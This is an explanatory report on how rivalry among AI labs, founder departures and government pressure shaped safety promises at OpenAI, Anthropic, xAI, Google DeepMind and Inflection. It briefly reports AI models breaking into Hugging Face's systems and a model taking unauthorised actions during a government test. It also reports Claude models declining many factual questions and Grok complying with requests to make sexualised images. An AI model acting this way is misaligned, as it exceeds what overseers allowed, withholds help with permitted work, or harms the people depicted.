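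The rivalry first weakened a restriction and then helped to restore part of it. Amodei told his staff in a memo that OpenAI's safeguards were largely for show, and later apologised for its tone. The memo leaked after the amendment, so the leak cannot have caused it. Anthropic's refusal probably did help bring the amendment about, because it gave OpenAI's users and employees a standard to hold the company to.

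The refusal hurt Anthropic. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one supply-chain designation of the company was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. In September, an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold another designation, made under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute is unlikely to explain the rewritten safety policy, despite the timing. Mowshowitz quotes an Anthropic employee who recalled early discussion of a similar policy in January 2025. Mowshowitz credits the company for standing up to the department, and is more hopeful about a laboratory taking a stand now than about its promise to take one later.

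### Testing each other's models

The two companies had cooperated the previous summer, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They published the results in August 2025. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model generally behaved as well as Claude models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced errors but made them less useful.

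OpenAI and Anthropic each let the other test its models and publish unflattering findings. In the same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's wider access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken the terms of service. Rivalry evidently didn't prevent cooperation on a limited task, but the tests didn't require either company to delay a model or give up a customer.

### Former colleagues sign the same letter

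On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, employees of the leading AI labs published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. By the next day there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* later reported more than 1,290. In a copy of the list from the first day, 533 signatories worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, and 267 of all those listed were anonymous.

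The signatories included people who had once worked together at OpenAI and now worked at four laboratories. Among them were Amodei of Anthropic, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Jakub Pachocki, who had stayed at OpenAI and become its chief scientist. Their old quarrels did not stop them from agreeing on this. But the signatories also accepted that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone, the same argument Kaplan had used to defend the weaker policy.

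The leaders had begun to agree before the letter appeared. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares proposals that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published within five weeks of each other. All three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model, Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States. Critics feared that such rules would entrench the largest companies, which can best afford to comply.

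### Why both companies paused training

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training that summer:

- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.
- **28 July:** "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. By 30 July Altman had said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training.
- **14 August:** Anthropic said that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.
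- **18 August:** OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, was still on hold.
- **Around 1 September:** Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry thought the pauses were a direct result of the letter. The evidence quoted for this is thin. A pseudonymous commentator, widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked online whether the pauses were a success story for the letter.

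Security incidents are a better explanation for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's pause to the break-in and to early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. It does not mention the letter. OpenAI had stopped some work immediately after the break-in. Anthropic's pause followed two incidents of its own, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government test.

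OpenAI was not entirely consistent about its reasons. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Forlini also noticed that the company's use of "pacing" echoed the letter. But Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, so the echo doesn't show that the letter influenced the company.

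Rivalry may have made both companies more cautious for a while. Nolan thought they appeared to be competing to look the most attentive to safety, without slowing so much that customers left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes no Anthropic founder in support of this, but it does report competition for staff. Several senior safety staff had already left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Under Albert Hirschman's theory, the threat of further departures would give managers a reason to listen, especially when a rival is hiring.

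The new precautions also required extra computing power for as long as they ran. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. A laboratory that skipped monitoring could do the same work without that extra computing power. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than occasional decisions to slow down.

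### Amodei's proposals and the White House accord

In his September essay, published four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei tried to make slowing down less of a disadvantage for any one company. Besides placing outside evaluators inside Anthropic, he proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

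*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei's main rivals responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that companies needed to pace development, and Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed work. Amodei, Musk and Altman had fought over OpenAI's purpose and leadership, but they now publicly agreed on the need to pace development.

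However, agreeing in public committed the companies to little. Berkowitz pointed out that they might also be trying to avoid harsher rules, with congressional elections less than two months away. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, their proposal was either another attempt to write rules that favoured them or an election stunt.

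Anthropic did take a further step, a training delay that Amodei disclosed at the end of November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also set out principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz lists as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing more generally.

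The speed limit would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Even if training took no time, that would allow only about four to six such steps a year. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block risky training, though he opposed a general pause. A law would put a cautious lab at less of a disadvantage because OpenAI and Anthropic would have to wait equally long. Sacks again objected that the plan would let the largest companies shape the rules to their advantage.

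Meanwhile, the White House had obtained voluntary promises through its Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later.

The accord gives the rivals some of the same duties at the same time, so none of them loses customers by being the only one to accept an audit. But neither the safety teams nor the auditors limit how fast the labs develop AI, and it is too early to know how independent the auditors will be. Amodei's essay preceded the accord by 17 days, but this is only weak evidence that he caused it, because the government had already been intervening for months.

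### Rivalry, incidents and government pressure

Rivalry alone cannot explain why the companies weakened their promises in 2025 and early 2026 and then became more cautious that summer. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing at least as hard in August as before, when both were reportedly preparing to go public. The main changes were the break-ins and the models' growing ability to speed up AI research. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work. Rivalry better explains why the companies asked for shared rules instead of restoring their own promises to stop.

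Government pressure may also have made shared rules more attractive to both companies. Officials had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks and had delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Those decisions concerned access to finished models, so they do not directly explain the pauses in training, but they made it more credible that Washington could impose a delay on both companies.

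Even if OpenAI and Anthropic ended their rivalry, both would still face competitive pressure from Google, Meta, SpaceX and Chinese laboratories. Amodei wrote in September that American companies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. By his argument, a six-month lead would allow a slowdown of at most six months unless China also slowed down, even if he and Altman trusted each other completely.

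## Do safety promises last longer when founders stay?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause while all of its founders were still at the company, so a lab can weaken a promise without losing a founder. Departures might make this more likely, because people who have left can no longer object from inside. Three other companies allow a rough test. xAI lost every co-founder Elon Musk had recruited. Google DeepMind kept Demis Hassabis as chief executive until August 2026. Inflection, a chatbot company, lost two of its three founders to Microsoft in March 2024.

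### How xAI lost eleven co-founders

Three of the eleven left before 2026, and the other eight left in the first three months of that year. The dates come from Nolan's *X-odus* (2026), The Next Web and DoNews, a Chinese technology site.

- **Mid-2024:** Kyle Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure, went to OpenAI.
- **February 2025:** Christian Szegedy left.
- **August 2025:** Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, left to start an investment fund.
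- **January 2026:** Greg Yang stepped down because he had Lyme disease, and became an informal adviser.
- **About 10 February:** Tony Wu, who led work on reasoning, and Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, announced their exits within about a day of each other.
- **Late February:** Toby Pohlen left.
- **By mid-March:** Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang had gone.
- **Late March:** Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, and Ross Nordeen, Musk's closest operational aide, were the last to go.

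Hardly any of the departing xAI co-founders complained in public. *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* (Curry, 2026) reports that Wu and Ba both spoke warmly of the company, and Ba promised to remain "a friend of the team".

Babuschkin came closest to giving safety as his reason. SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, is leaving the company* (2025) reports that he wanted to work on AI that is "safe and beneficial to humanity". The Decoder's *A conversation with Max Tegmark inspired AI co-founder Igor Babuschkin* traces the decision to a talk with Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute. Babuschkin's fund would back start-ups working on safety, but also ones building AI agents. He described what he wanted to do next and did not present his exit as a protest.

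People may also have left xAI for other reasons. SpaceX's purchase valued xAI at $250 billion, and several people who left used money from the merger to start companies, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Musk said that some people had left because of a reorganisation, so some exits may not have been voluntary. In March he said that xAI was "not built right the first time around" and that he was rebuilding it.

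### Safety at xAI before most of the exits

xAI's safety work was already thin when most of the co-founders were there. In July 2025, with nine of the eleven still at the company, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, the safety report that leading laboratories usually publish with a new model, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). For most of that year its AI safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other competitors had dozens. That figure comes from former staff interviewed by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation.

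According to the same investigation, xAI loosened its rules on sexual material in 2025 as Musk pressed staff to make Grok more popular. Safety teams at X, the social network that had merged with xAI, repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. In early December, three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced they were leaving. That month xAI built its image editor into X, where anyone with an account could use it.

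The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. Eight of the eleven co-founders were still at xAI at the time, so the later departures cannot have caused the failure.

The loss of the three safety employees just before it could have contributed. But the weakness was there long before December. One worker had been seeing requests to "undress" people since the spring and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

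xAI then tightened some of its safeguards while its co-founders were leaving. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. X announced limits on sexualised images of real people, and xAI began recruiting more safety staff. The limits had gaps, since Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still make such images in the Grok app. Even so, outside pressure achieved more in a few weeks than the co-founders' presence had in the previous year.

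### Was it Musk or Ba?

Former staff disagree about who at xAI was to blame. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) quotes one who said that the company had let its safety team go and that "Safety is a dead org at xAI". Another said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship. Both spoke anonymously, and the first account seems inconsistent with the new recruitment unless xAI was replacing people it had just lost.

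In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, former xAI engineer Devin Kim blames Ba, his supervisor. He claims that Musk expected proper safety testing, but that Ba flouted those instructions and rejected the safety measures Kim proposed. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment.

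Kim is seeking damages, and his claims are only allegations. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that he also told a New York City Council hearing in October about Grok's risks. If Kim is right, Ba, the co-founder in charge of safety, was an obstacle to it, and his exit might have made xAI safer. The selection effect depends on what the people who leave believed, which their job titles don't reliably show.

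New Mexico has since sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that the state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that staff warnings were ignored. The case might produce sworn evidence about who ignored them.

### What changed in xAI's safety framework

xAI's written promises can be compared more precisely. In its first draft, from February 2025, xAI (2025) covered only models it had not begun to develop and promised an update within three months. The update took six. xAI (2025) dated the full version 20 August, a week after Babuschkin left. xAI (2025) revised it in December to comply with California's SB 53 but kept its numerical limits. Those limits are missing from the version by xAI (2026) that took effect on 30 June 2026, three months after the last co-founder left.

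| | August and December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology and chemistry questions | Grok answers fewer than 1 in 20 | No published limit |
| Dishonesty | Less than 1 in 2 on the MASK test | No published limit |
| Tests | Named, including four on weapons and hacking | Mostly unnamed |
| Staff who report breaches | Anonymity and protection from retaliation | Staff can raise incidents, with no stated protection |
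| Decision to release | Benefits may outweigh a risk that a test has found | Only if xAI judges the risks acceptable |
| Full risk assessment | No stated interval | At least once a year |

MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when someone pressures it to lie. xAI's limit was lax, because a model that was dishonest in 49 of 100 cases would pass. But MASK is a public test, so outsiders could run it and see whether Grok met the limit. They couldn't check the biology and chemistry limit this way, because it relied on xAI's own set of questions. Under the 2026 version, xAI decides what counts as acceptable and doesn't publish the limit.

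The new version is stronger in other ways. xAI now also assesses the risk of large-scale manipulation and plans its security against insiders and state-sponsored hackers. In August 2025, it claimed only enough security to stop "a motivated non-state actor". The missing protection for staff also matters less than it would have a year earlier, because California's law now protects some of them.

The timing fits the selection effect, since the limits survived while eight co-founders remained and disappeared after all of them had left. But no departed co-founder is known to have defended those limits, and legal requirements could also explain the change. xAI took its four main categories of risk from the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, which suggests that it rewrote the document largely to satisfy European rules. SB 53 had also made it legally risky to set a precise limit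 that a future model might miss, so xAI had a reason to be vaguer regardless of who worked there.

In July the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F and moved it from fourth place to seventh. Its reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, or of a procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. Their evidence predated the new version, which does make release depend on a risk assessment. But without published thresholds, outsiders can't tell when xAI should have held a model back.

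### DeepMind's bid for independence

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. As conditions of the sale, they asked that Google not use their technology for military purposes and that an ethics board oversee it. Google reportedly agreed to both, but it never published the terms or named the board's members.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofits, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

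DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* points out that Google owned the company and paid for its large losses. OpenAI's critics could appeal to two attorneys general because OpenAI had begun as a charity, but DeepMind had always been a business, so no official had a duty to protect its mission. The founders could threaten to resign, but Google would still have owned the models and employed most of the staff.

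Suleyman had already left DeepMind when the talks failed. He went on leave in 2019, moved to Google that December and left Google in early 2022. Press reports linked his leave to complaints about his management style, for which he later apologised. His exit is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a founder leaves over safety.

### Google drops its pledge on weapons

In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a defence contract, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google removed the pledge from its AI Principles in February 2025.

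Hassabis was still running Google DeepMind when he co-signed the company's post, which defended the new principles by citing global competition for leadership in AI. Eleven years earlier, he had wanted a ban on military use as a condition of selling his company. A founder who stays can keep defending a promise, but he can also change his mind or lend his reputation to a decision he could not have stopped.

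In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned in June after arguing internally against such work for months. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher, stayed and publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

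A group of London staff started a union drive in May, the first formal attempt to unionise a leading AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. By August, neither the resignation nor the union drive had ended the deal.

Hassabis gave up the title of DeepMind chief executive on 5 August 2026 and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Pichai. Engineers told Nolan that this moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California, but Google denied it. The change came 18 months after Google dropped the pledge, so it cannot have caused that decision.

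Google DeepMind expanded another of its promises while Hassabis, a founder, remained in charge. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a version that covered more kinds of risk, and the company updated it in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute credited the framework with covering manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. But under Hassabis the company also weakened its commitment to pause, so it promised less about what it would do if it found a danger.

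### Inflection after its founders left

Suleyman started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. In July 2023, Inflection was one of the first seven companies to accept the White House's voluntary commitments. In March 2024, Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff moved to Microsoft, which paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection got a new chief executive and switched from its consumer chatbot to selling AI to businesses.

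Inflection is not known to have withdrawn from the commitments, but they soon had little to apply to. They covered only models beyond the industry frontier, and the company had lost most of the people who might have built one. Its founders had joined another company that had signed the same commitments.

Two months after they left, Inflection joined the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have done so, including Microsoft but not Inflection. Inflection's new managers were evidently willing to make the promise, but there is no sign that they kept it. They may have thought a framework pointless once Inflection stopped trying to build the most advanced models.

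### Stayed or left, kept or weakened

| Promise | Founders at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's numerical limits | Musk stayed, all eleven co-founders had left | Removed by June 2026 |
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | Hassabis stayed | Removed in February 2025 |
| Google DeepMind's safety framework | Hassabis stayed | Covers more risks, but with a weaker pause commitment |
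| Anthropic's promise to pause | All stayed | Removed in February 2026 |
| Inflection's White House commitments | Suleyman and Simonyan left | Not known to be withdrawn, but with little left to cover |

Keeping founders doesn't guarantee that a safety promise will last, since Google and Anthropic each dropped one while their founders held senior posts. It is much harder to say whether departures raise the risk, partly because xAI can be classified either way. It counts as a company whose founders left if we go by its eleven other co-founders, but Musk also founded it and stayed in control throughout. If xAI is instead counted as a company whose founder stayed, the table has no clear case of a promise weakening after founders left.

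With so few cases, chance could easily produce this pattern. If laboratories whose founders stay weakened their promises only half the time, two laboratories would still both do so a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). If the rate were 30%, both would do so 9% of the time. Promises that a laboratory quietly kept are also easy to miss, as with the earlier technology companies.

### When the same pressure causes both

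A larger sample alone would not settle the question, because founders may leave after a promise has begun to weaken. WhatsApp's founders did, and much of xAI's poor safety record came before most of its founder departures. Counting every company where founders left and promises weakened would then exaggerate the effect of leaving.

A third factor, such as commercial pressure, can also cause both founders' departures and weakened safety promises. In a hypothetical group of 100 laboratories, half are under heavy commercial pressure and half are under light pressure. Each laboratory under heavy pressure has a 60% chance of losing a founder and, independently, a 60% chance of weakening a promise. Under light pressure, each chance is 20%. Departures have no effect on promises in this example.

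| | Founders leave | Promise weakened | Founders stay | Promise weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy pressure | 30 | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| Light pressure | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 20 (50%) | 60 | 20 (33%) |

Within each row, the risk is the same whether founders leave or stay, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the totals alone that losing a founder raised the risk from 33% to 50%.

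Competition, money and law all work like this in the real cases. xAI was behind OpenAI and Anthropic, which frustrated its staff and gave Musk a reason to loosen restrictions to attract users. The SpaceX merger made it easier for co-founders to afford to leave, and it also made xAI part of a company preparing to go public. New laws led several labs to rewrite their frameworks in the same months, whether or not their founders had stayed.

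A better test would use departures unrelated to a lab's direction. Ewens and Marx took this approach when they used changes in state employment law to study founders who were replaced. The nearest example at xAI is Yang's departure because of illness. But seven other co-founders left within about ten weeks of him, so nobody could separate the effect of his absence from theirs.
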